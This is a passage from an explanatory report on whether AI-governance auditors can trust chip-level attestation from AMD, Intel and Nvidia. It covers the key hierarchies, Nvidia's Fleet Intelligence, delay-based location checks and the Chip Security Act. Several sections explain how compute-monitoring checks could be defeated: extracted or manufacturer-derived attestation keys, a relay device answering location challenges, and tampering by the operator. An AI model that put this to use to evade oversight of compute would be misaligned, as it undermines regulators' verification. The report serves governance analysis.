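# Hardware auditability of trusted execution environments: must AI governance trust the chip manufacturer?

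## What is a trusted execution environment, and what does its attestation prove?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps the programs and data inside it out of reach of whoever runs the machine. A chip with a TEE can also issue an attestation report, a signed statement that identifies, for a remote party, the software in the protected area and the version of the chip's firmware, the low-level code that comes with the chip. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out machines with TEEs to customers who want to use a cloud server without exposing their data to its owner. Researchers in AI governance are interested in TEEs because a regulator or a treaty body could use data-centre chips' reports of what they are running to check an AI company's claims about its computers, without reading the company's secrets or its users' conversations.

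The operator is whoever runs the machine and has physical access to it. The auditor is the regulator, treaty body or other outsider who relies on the attestation report. The manufacturer designs and sells the chip and certifies its keys; the most important manufacturers here are AMD, Intel and Nvidia. With attestation, the auditor does not have to trust the operator's claims about what the machine is doing, but does have to trust the manufacturer's claims about the chip. Hardware auditability is the degree to which anyone other than the manufacturer can check those claims about the chip.

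### How the chip keeps the operator out

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor, whether an administrator, an intruder or the cloud company itself. A TEE blocks this access. The type most relevant to AI is the confidential virtual machine, which protects a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run in it without being rewritten.

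AMD's SEV-SNP is a useful example because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it in detail, from the circuits up. (The three work at Confidential.ai, which makes attestation tools.) Isolation begins with memory encryption. Data is readable only inside the processor package, in the registers and caches. An encryption engine encrypts it on its way out to the memory chips, using a different key for each virtual machine. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, generates those keys and never releases them to the main processor's software. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory therefore gets ciphertext.

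Encryption stops an operator from reading a page of memory, but the operator can still replace the page with an old copy or swap it with another, and the software inside would carry on with the wrong data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for each 4-kilobyte page, which virtual machine owns it and the address at which it should appear. The hardware checks this table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory. If the hypervisor assigns a new page, the hardware marks its entry as unaccepted, and only the virtual machine can accept it. If software encounters an unaccepted page at an address it had already accepted, the hypervisor has changed the page at that address, and the software should stop. The design is intended to ensure that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error (AMD, 2020).

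The operator can still shut down the virtual machine or refuse to run it. It can also observe side channels, such as timing, cache use and patterns of memory access, which leak information about the data even while it stays encrypted.

Other manufacturers sell their own versions:

- Intel SGX, an older design, protects a single application in a region called an enclave, and developers have to write software specially for it.
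- Intel TDX protects whole virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains.
- AMD SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines; Singh, in *SEV-SNP Overview*, dates the first processors that support it to 2021.
- Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) does the same for chips built on Arm's designs, in protected virtual machines called realms.
- Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, trace it to the Hopper generation, and Red Hat (2026) listed Hopper and Blackwell as supported, with Rubin to follow.

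### Measurements, reports and certificates

Isolation alone doesn't assure someone in another country, because the operator could run the software with every protection off and claim otherwise. The chip has to produce evidence, starting with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software or settings that the hardware recorded when it loaded them. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one byte of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one.

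SEV-SNP builds its measurement page by page. As the secure processor loads each page of the virtual machine's initial memory, it calculates

D(n) = SHA-384[ D(n−1), hash of page n, address, page type, permissions ]

where SHA-384 is the hash function and D(n−1) is the result from the page before. Because every step takes in the previous one, the final value depends on the content of the pages, their addresses and the order of loading. In a typical set-up it covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up files, the kernel's start-up settings and the initial state of the processor.

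The measurement taken at boot does not cover anything the machine loads afterwards. This is a problem for AI because a large model's weights are usually loaded later, from a disk or a network. The measured software can address this by checking whatever loads next. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a design by the company Tinfoil in which the measured start-up settings commit to a configuration file. The chip attests to a small program that runs first, and this program enforces the file's requirements on everything loaded later.

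The attestation report contains the final measurement, the firmware versions, security settings such as whether debugging is on, an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the software inside can set to any value. The secure processor signs the report with a private key called the attestation key. On AMD's chips, this key is derived from secrets fused into the silicon during manufacture and from the firmware version, so a firmware update changes it. In Intel's TDX, as *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes, the processor first protects the measurements with a code that only the same machine can check, and a special SGX enclave then checks the code and issues the signed version for outsiders. Anyone who relies on TDX attestation therefore also relies on SGX.

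A signature proves nothing if the verifier doesn't know whose key made it, so each chip comes with a certificate chain, a series of signatures that links its attestation key to the manufacturer's root key. AMD's chain has three levels. The root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key. An outsider needs to hold only AMD's root certificate to check a report from any AMD chip.

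The root of trust consists of the keys, boot code and circuits that everything else relies on and that nothing beneath them checks. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how remote attestation works, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for the parts that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence is generated about them. The manufacturer usually does the vouching. A wider term, the trusted computing base, covers all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the TEE's security guarantees to hold. For SEV-SNP, this means the processor, the secure processor and its firmware, the cryptographic algorithms, and the code that the customer puts inside. The customer gains by no longer having to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's management software, but Asad and colleagues point out that this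 replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

### Why an AI workload needs two reports

A large AI model runs mostly on GPUs. A GPU has its own cores and memory, which the central processor (CPU) does not manage. The measurements in a CPU's report do not show what firmware the GPU is running or whether the GPU's protections are on, so an operator could connect a sound confidential virtual machine to a GPU that exposes everything it receives.

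The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory, so, according to Nvidia, the GPU's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and passes data through an encrypted buffer in shared memory. Before the driver agrees on an encryption key with the GPU, it needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing vendor, says that every H100, the main data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, has a private key fused in at production, and that Nvidia certifies the matching public key. To provide this evidence, the GPU hashes its firmware as it boots, then signs the result along with the values needed to set up the encrypted session.

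An auditor therefore needs one report that leads back to AMD's or Intel's root key and another that leads back to Nvidia's. A server with eight GPUs has eight such GPU keys. Intel and Nvidia have built a service that combines the two kinds of evidence. According to Intel's documentation, Intel's service checks the TDX report itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and includes Nvidia's result in its own. This is convenient, but the auditor still has to trust both manufacturers because Intel does not examine the GPU independently.

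### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose an agreement allows an AI company to offer one approved model, with safety filters and a usage log. An auditor wants to remotely check a particular server, which has an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

Much of the auditor's work comes before checking the attestation. The auditor reviews the source code of the serving software, builds it, and calculates the measurement that a chip should record when it loads the result. Every build must be identical to the last byte, because a different timestamp in one file changes the hash. Without the review, a matching measurement is meaningless. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a software hash becomes meaningful to cloud customers only when it is tied to something like an audit.

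The auditor now generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server. Software inside the confidential virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and requests a report from the secure processor with that hash in the 64-byte field. The request travels over a channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The secure processor returns a signed report of about a kilobyte, which the software sends to the auditor with the public key.

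The auditor reads the chip's identifier and firmware version from the report, then downloads the matching certificates and the list of revoked certificates from AMD. It should compare the root certificate with a copy it already holds, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It then checks that AMD's root key signed the intermediate certificate, that the intermediate key signed the chip's certificate, and that the chip's attestation key signed the report.

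At this point the auditor knows only that a key certified by AMD signed the report. The auditor must still check the contents. The measurement must equal the hash of the reviewed software, debugging must be off, and the firmware must be no older than a version the auditor accepts. The 64-byte field must match the nonce and the public key. The nonce rules out an old report replayed to hide a later change, and the public key lets the auditor open an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine just checked. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a nonce fixes the time of the signature only roughly and does not show how long ago the chip collected the values. A measurement taken at launch may be weeks old when the chip signs it.

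The GPU goes through a similar check. The reviewed software collects the H100's signed report and verifies its certificates up to Nvidia's root key. It then compares the firmware measurements with reference values, which Nvidia supplies, according to the technical notes *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*. A match shows that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia recognises. The auditor's evidence about which model the GPU is serving comes from the CPU-side software, so that software has to check the weights before loading them.

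In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) ran a small version of such an exchange on a software emulation of a security chip, with one measurement standing in for the identity of an AI model. A fresh report from the expected state passed. When he substituted a different model measurement, the signature remained valid but the comparison failed, and when he replayed the first report against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. Verification also failed when he attached a forged record of the AI system's output to a valid report. The protocol therefore works, at least when the signer is trustworthy. Sokolov notes that an emulated chip provides no evidence about a real one, and that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor rather than removing the need for it.

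### What the auditor has assumed

If everything matches, the auditor would like to conclude that a genuine AMD chip with known firmware launched exactly the software the auditor reviewed. This would not rule out a bug that the review missed, or someone breaking into the software after launch. Those are problems for software auditors and would remain even on a perfect chip. The conclusion about the hardware depends on five further assumptions.

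1. **Only a genuine chip holds a certified key.** Whoever has a chip's key, or the power to certify a new one, can in principle sign a report with any measurement and no chip at all, as Gloria Z observes. Birkholz and colleagues likewise warn that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise the factory process that installs the keys. The danger is practical as well: researchers have extracted the secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD's processors.

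2. **The firmware does what its supplier claims.** The secure processor's firmware takes part in measuring the software and producing the report. The report gives the firmware's version number, which identifies the code without showing that the code is correct. A flaw or a deliberate backdoor in that version could put a false measurement under a valid signature.

3. **The design enforces the isolation.** The table of memory pages has to stop every forbidden access, including the ones its designers did not think of. AMD's own white paper asks readers to treat each feature it describes as a goal, with no guarantee that the product fully achieves it. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who built a system for attesting facts about AI models on Intel and Nvidia chips, simply take the correctness of both manufacturers' hardware as given. Most work in the field does so somewhere.

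4. **The chip was built to that design.** The manufacturer usually hands its design to a foundry, a separate company that fabricates the silicon. A perfect design is no help if someone altered the circuits on the way. Asad and colleagues list the absence of backdoors from manufacture among the things that a user of SEV-SNP has to trust.

5. **Nobody has tampered with the chip since.** AMD's white paper puts attacks on the memory connections of a running machine outside what SEV-SNP defends against, because they take physical access and considerable resources. For a cloud customer this is often reasonable, since the cloud company has a reputation to lose and little to gain. In a treaty the operator is the party under inspection. It has the machine in its own building, and it may have a government's resources behind it.

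The signature shows only that someone signed a particular string of bytes with a particular private key, and the certificate chain links that key's certificate to the manufacturer's root key. A signature made with a stolen key would pass the same check, as would one made with a genuine key in a chip with faulty firmware or altered circuits. Evidence for the five assumptions therefore has to come from somewhere other than the report.

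## What do governments and treaty proposals want attested hardware to prove?

How much the five assumptions matter depends on what an auditor wants a report to prove and who would gain from a false one. Proposals for AI rules would mostly use hardware to support four claims: that a particular model ran, that the software around it contained the required safeguards, that a job used no more than a stated amount of computation, and that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several of these, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

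### What an auditor might want to check

Today's TEEs are best suited to proving a model's identity, because measured software can check the hash of the weights before loading them while the company keeps the weights secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could also use TEEs to test a model without direct access to its weights. The hash only identifies a file, so people still have to find out whether the model in it is safe.

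Some safeguards are separate programs, such as a filter that screens users' requests or a log of what they asked, which the chip can measure like any other software. Others are behaviours trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, and these are stored in the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that training a model on ten specially written examples, for less than $0.20, can undermine its safety training. Retraining changes the weights, so a machine that checks their hash would reject the altered model. But anyone with a copy of the weights could still run the altered model on a server that issues no attestation reports.

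Regulators care about computation because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

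An attestation report does not fill that gap by itself, because it identifies the software a chip loaded, not how much computation the chip performed. Somebody also has to add up the computation across chips. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, would need almost 800 years to reach the EU threshold alone, but ten thousand of them would need about a month. The auditor therefore needs reliable counts from thousands of chips over several weeks, plus some way to bound the computation on chips that report nothing.

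O'Gara and colleagues also want to verify which chips are connected to each other, because training a leading model requires very fast links between many chips. If the chips encrypted the traffic on those links, an auditor could check which chips are in a cluster and a regulator could limit the cluster's size.

The interest in location comes mainly from export controls. A chip owner in Malaysia could use a location report to show that its chips have not gone on to China. O'Gara and colleagues think that governments with good enough evidence might feel less need to extend export bans to more countries, but that relaxing existing bans could require extremely high confidence.

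Some proposals would also give someone control over the chip, which is a much larger power than reading its reports. Under offline licensing, a chip would run at full performance only while it held a valid cryptographic licence, so whoever issues the licences could stop the chip from working.

### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D", or speculative. Where his sources disagree, he takes the more cautious rating. His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would depend on most are the least mature on the list. These are counting computation inside the chip, cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model, and enforcement built into hardware.

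Most of the monitoring methods he rates as deployable don't rely on attestation. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large computing job. Software trained to recognise AI workloads from such signals has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested how well it works when a customer disguises the work, and a power meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. On-chip counting is attractive because it would directly measure the quantity in the rules.

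Ansari compares three designs for it:

- **Many small locks.** Petrie proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence and uses up an allowance as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but every block sits exposed on the chip's surface.
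- **One guarded gatekeeper.** In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, a separate "guarantee processor" sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors every instruction and data transfer, so it can count operations without counting any twice. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published what passing all the traffic through it would cost in performance.
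- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Adapting these counters would be cheapest. Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined cheat because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can reach them.

All three designs require the auditor to trust that somebody has built the counter as described. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then, advanced chip manufacture may no longer be concentrated in few enough companies for governments to impose requirements on them.

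TEEs are more mature, since anyone can rent one, but O'Gara and colleagues treat them as only one of seven components of a verification system. The others include secure meters, clocks, tamper-proofing and monotonic counters, which can only go up, so an operator can't restore an old, lower total. They consider strong protection against physical tampering, possibly by states, an open research problem.

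Ansari thinks the standard for chips should be tamper evidence, rather than that nobody can break into them. An operator might manage to open a chip, but would leave traces. He models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material. Tamper evidence is more achievable than a chip nobody can break into, and it suits a treaty that allows inspectors to visit and look for the traces. It does little about a flaw that the manufacturer put there, because the chip would contain the flaw even if its seal were untouched.

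The findings are similar for AI systems in use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models after release and finds that fifteen have some commercial technology behind them. This rating measures only whether a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not whether it would satisfy a regulator. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state-level operator that wants to cheat, for example by lying about which model it is running. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgements. A second rater repeated seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

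### Three settings for the same report

A signed report can be good enough for one auditor and nearly worthless to another, depending mostly on who can physically reach the chip, who might persuade the manufacturer to cheat, and whose law applies if someone does.

| | Customer of a cloud operator | Regulator of a domestic company | Rival states under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical access** | The cloud operator | The company under scrutiny, or the cloud it rents from | The inspected state, or companies it controls |
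| **Who might collude with the manufacturer** | The cloud operator, as a large buyer of chips | The AI company, as a large buyer of chips | The manufacturer's home government |
| **Law** | The contract and ordinary commercial law | The regulator's own law, which may not reach a foreign manufacturer | The treaty, with no court above both sides |

Manufacturers designed TEEs for the cloud customer. A manufacturer that helped the cloud company cheat would risk its reputation with every other buyer for very little gain, so the customer can reasonably trust the manufacturer.

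The regulator's position is harder because the party with access to the machines may now profit from a false report. An AI company that spends billions of dollars on chips also has some influence over the company that sells them. But the regulator can use its legal powers to demand records, question engineers and send inspectors, so the attestation report is only one piece of evidence. Those powers are weaker if the manufacturer is abroad. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so a European regulator that relied on their reports would depend on companies whose designs and signing keys are mostly beyond its reach.

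The two sides of a treaty may have different reasons to distrust a chip's report. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, and both used Nvidia chips. An American auditor checking a Chinese data centre would worry mainly that the operator could take a chip to a state laboratory and try to extract its key. A Chinese auditor checking an American data centre would have the same worry, and would also worry that the US government might get Nvidia to certify a false key. If China used Huawei's chips instead, the American auditor would have that second worry about Huawei and the Chinese government. In either case, a government that suspected a false report could demand an inspection or leave the treaty, but it could not take the manufacturer to a court that both sides accept.

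### Fleet Intelligence, a working case

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that checks chips in other companies' buildings. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and is ordinarily used for maintenance. According to Nvidia, a program called an agent runs on each server, collects data on the GPUs' power use, temperature, utilisation, errors, network links, and software and firmware versions, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia has released the agent's source code and says it only reads machine data and cannot change the server's settings. None of the data identifies the model that is running or its safeguards.

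The service also attests the GPUs, daily or on demand. Nvidia's own verification service compares the firmware measurements with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This is convenient for an owner who wants to find outdated or altered GPUs. But because Nvidia also certified the key and wrote the firmware, the check would not settle an auditor's doubts about Nvidia.

Attestation works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The service monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest them, and later releases added monitoring for two older families, Ampere and Ada Lovelace. Attestation therefore excludes chips that smugglers want. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025.

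This form of attestation is also limited to systems that are not in confidential computing mode, according to Nvidia's installation guide. Fleet Intelligence uses the signing technology that Nvidia developed for its TEE, but on GPUs whose TEE protection is off. The check can show that a GPU is genuine and has recognised firmware, but not that its owner is unable to read or alter the work running on it.

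Nvidia first announced the service as opt-in. On 30 November 2026, it said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there. The aim is to verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

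Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues give the same figure as an example of what a single leading developer uses to train its models. The new requirement should increase coverage, but it is unclear how strictly Nvidia will apply it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor the method it will use to check location during audits.

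The method matters because the operator supplies one kind of location data in the system. Nvidia's *Usage* guide for the agent describes an optional "compute zone" label, which groups machines by data centre, state or country. Whoever enrols the server can enter, change or clear this label. Users can also request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, a feature listed under version 1.5 in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature would show that Nvidia issued the report, but not that a compute zone label was correct.

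The operator can also turn the agent off or remove the server from the service. A smuggler would presumably never install the agent. An auditor would notice a missing chip only by comparing the service's records with a list of every chip sold and its approved destination.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

A better test of location uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Before the service was generally available, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia had built a feature to estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains the general method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the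 landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the distance to the chip is at most

distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark if the signal travels by fibre. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take 25 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre. A direct radio link would raise the limit only to 1,500 km, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second.

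The result is an upper bound on distance, not a position. Real cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius, so an honest chip can look farther away than it is. A dishonest operator can also add delay, but cannot remove it. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Still, PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the accuracy of Nvidia's version as similar to estimating a position from an internet address. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but probably not to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

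The method looks affordable. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the method would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks, which would avoid some of the server cost.

The delay shows only how far away the signing device is, and the landmark relies on the signature to identify that device as the chip. Suppose a smuggler extracts the attestation key from a GPU in Malaysia, copies it to an ordinary computer there, and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer in Malaysia can answer each challenge within 10 ms with a valid signature. The smuggler needs this second signing device because leaving the key in the GPU and forwarding the challenges to Shenzhen would add a detectable delay.

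The manufacturer could certify another key under the same chip's identity without breaking into the chip. If the manufacturer also runs the landmarks, as in the version that TRT World describes, an outsider has to trust its measurements too. Delay-based location therefore works well against a smuggler who cannot extract keys. Its effectiveness against a state depends on how well the chip protects its key, and a rival of the manufacturer's home country would also have to trust the manufacturer.

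Even an accurate report of a chip's location does not show who is using it. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act and the backdoor dispute

The US Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December 2026. As of 4 December, Congress still had to release the final text and pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

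The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

The bill may not require attestation, however. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic visits to the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before a visit. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill, and asks for reliable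 verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". The final text may differ.

Nvidia and other chip companies resisted the idea for some time. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the proposed tracking "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether it was technically feasible. Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which weakens the argument that tracking cannot be done, at least for customers who cooperate.

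The commercial worry behind the resistance was real. In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could act as backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied it, and when it announced the monitoring service, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The service is compatible with that denial because it is software that customers install, although its attestation relies on a key inside the chip.

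Transformer points out that neither delay-based location nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. TRT World cites security specialists who say engineers can build location checks without weakening a chip or exposing its owner's data. Both are good reasons to think a harmless design is possible. But the regulator was asking about the chips Nvidia had sold in China, and Nvidia answered with a statement that a buyer could not easily check.

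## Who makes the attestation keys, and who could sign a false report?

The first of the five assumptions behind an attestation report is that only a genuine chip holds a certified key. This fails if anyone else has a copy of a chip's private key, or can use the manufacturer's certificate authority (the keys and computers that issue its certificates) to certify a new key. The manufacturer can always certify new keys because it issues the certificates. Whether it could also have copies of the chips' private keys depends on how those keys get into the chips, which differs between Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

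### Intel keeps one of the chip's two secrets

Intel puts two secret keys, the root provisioning key and the root seal key, into the fuses of each processor during manufacture. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS's evaluation of a Google cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, describes both. Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. The root seal key is supposed to exist only in the chip.

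Intel generates the root provisioning key at an offline facility before fusing it into the processor, according to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*. The technical notes *Remote Attestation* say Intel keeps a copy so that the facility can repeat the processor's calculations and derive the same key. Intel can then recognise a genuine processor without the secret crossing a network. On Intel's forum, a user called essencejay asked whether the company also knows the root seal key and was told that Intel does not keep it. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because they cannot tell whether a copy was deleted or hidden.

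The two secrets do different jobs when a TDX machine issues a report:

1. The processor passes the virtual machine's measurements to the quoting enclave, the SGX enclave that signs reports for outsiders.
2. The quoting enclave derives its attestation key from the root seal key and signs the report with it.
3. Another Intel enclave arranges for a provisioning certification key (PCK), which belongs to that processor, to sign the attestation key.
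4. Intel certifies the PCK, through an intermediate authority that leads up to Intel's root key.

If Intel really has no copy of the root seal key, it cannot calculate the attestation key. But it doesn't need to, because it can calculate the PCK. In an ordinary certificate request, a device generates a key pair, keeps the private half and submits only the public half. CENSUS points out that with Intel's service, the processor instead sends an encrypted identifier, which Intel uses to look up the processor's key material. Intel can derive the private half of the PCK from that material.

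Intel could generate a new attestation key on any computer, sign it with the PCK of a real processor, and use the new key to sign a report with any measurement. The certificate chain would be valid. CENSUS calls this unlikely because it would be a malicious act by Intel, but notes that no other party in the system could do this.

The processors in a multi-processor server share a set of platform root keys, and Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* describes a separate service for registering those keys with Intel.

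Intel's original attestation service used Intel's anonymous signature scheme, and software had to reach the service over the internet each time it checked a report. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* describes a newer scheme in which a verifier can download Intel's certificates occasionally and check reports itself. Checking reports this way prevents Intel from seeing or blocking individual checks, but it doesn't change who can derive the PCK.

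### AMD derives a key for every firmware version

AMD calls its attestation key, which changes with the firmware, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain why AMD introduced the versions. Its older chips signed with one permanent key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge reports that appeared to come from the newest firmware, and updates could not repair the damage.

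The newer design starts from a secret seed in the chip and hashes it a different number of times for each firmware version. Suppose the highest possible version is 5, the seed is S and the hash function is H. Firmware version v then receives

value(v) = S hashed (5 − v) times

so version 4 receives H(S) and version 3 receives H(H(S)). Version 4 can calculate version 3's value by hashing its own once more. Version 3 cannot calculate version 4's, because it would have to run the hash function backwards. If an attacker steals the value from version 3, AMD can fix the flaw and release version 4, and auditors can refuse reports from anything older. The attacker still has H(H(S)), which is useless for signing as version 4.

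On real chips, version numbers go up to 255. Code permanently built into the chip does the hashing, then locks the seed away before any updatable firmware runs. It also hashes the value once more, with a different prefix, before turning it into a key, so even the highest version never receives the seed itself. The chip repeats the procedure for the next layers of firmware, each with its own version number.

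AMD deliberately lets newer firmware derive older keys. This allows customer data encrypted under a key tied to the old version to move to the new one, according to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*. The firmware receives a value from the chain, and all the older keys can be derived from it. Asad and colleagues write that knowing the VCEK for one version does not help an attacker compute any other, which is true of the finished signing key but not of this value.

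Anyone who has the seed S can calculate the chip's key for every version, including ones that AMD has not released, so no update would lock them out. Shen and Qin, who extracted the seed from the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, note that AMD publishes nothing about how the chip protects it.

### Does AMD have copies of the seeds?

The way AMD issues certificates strongly suggests that it can derive its chips' attestation keys itself, although AMD does not say so. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a verifier asks AMD's Key Distribution Service for a certificate by sending the chip's identifier and firmware version numbers. The service, which uses hardware security modules, creates a new certificate for each request and does not store it. The certificate contains the chip's public key for those firmware versions.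 The chip takes no part in the exchange and may have left the factory years before AMD wrote the firmware.

AMD must therefore either have recorded the public keys for all future versions in advance or be able to calculate them. On its Milan processors, three of the version numbers in a request can run from 0 to 127 and the fourth from 0 to 255, which makes

128 × 128 × 128 × 256 ≈ 537 million

possible combinations for each chip. The public keys alone would take up at least 25 gigabytes per chip. It is much more likely that AMD keeps the seed, or a value derived from it, and calculates the key pair when someone asks. The calculation that gives the public half also gives the private half.

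This explanation fits a passage in the specification, which says customers can fetch certificates for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so that upgrades go smoothly. The document is not entirely consistent, because its list of error codes says the service rejects version numbers above the latest. None of this shows that AMD has ever used a chip's private key, or that an employee could easily get one out of the HSMs, but it does mean that an auditor should not assume the chip is the only place where the key can exist.

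In AMD's three-level chain, the intermediate key is also more exposed than the root key. Asad and colleagues say that AMD keeps its root key in HSMs and uses it only to sign intermediate keys, which happens rarely enough to allow careful procedures. But the intermediate key signs a certificate each time someone requests one, so it must always be available to a service on the open internet.

### The cloud provider's alternative key

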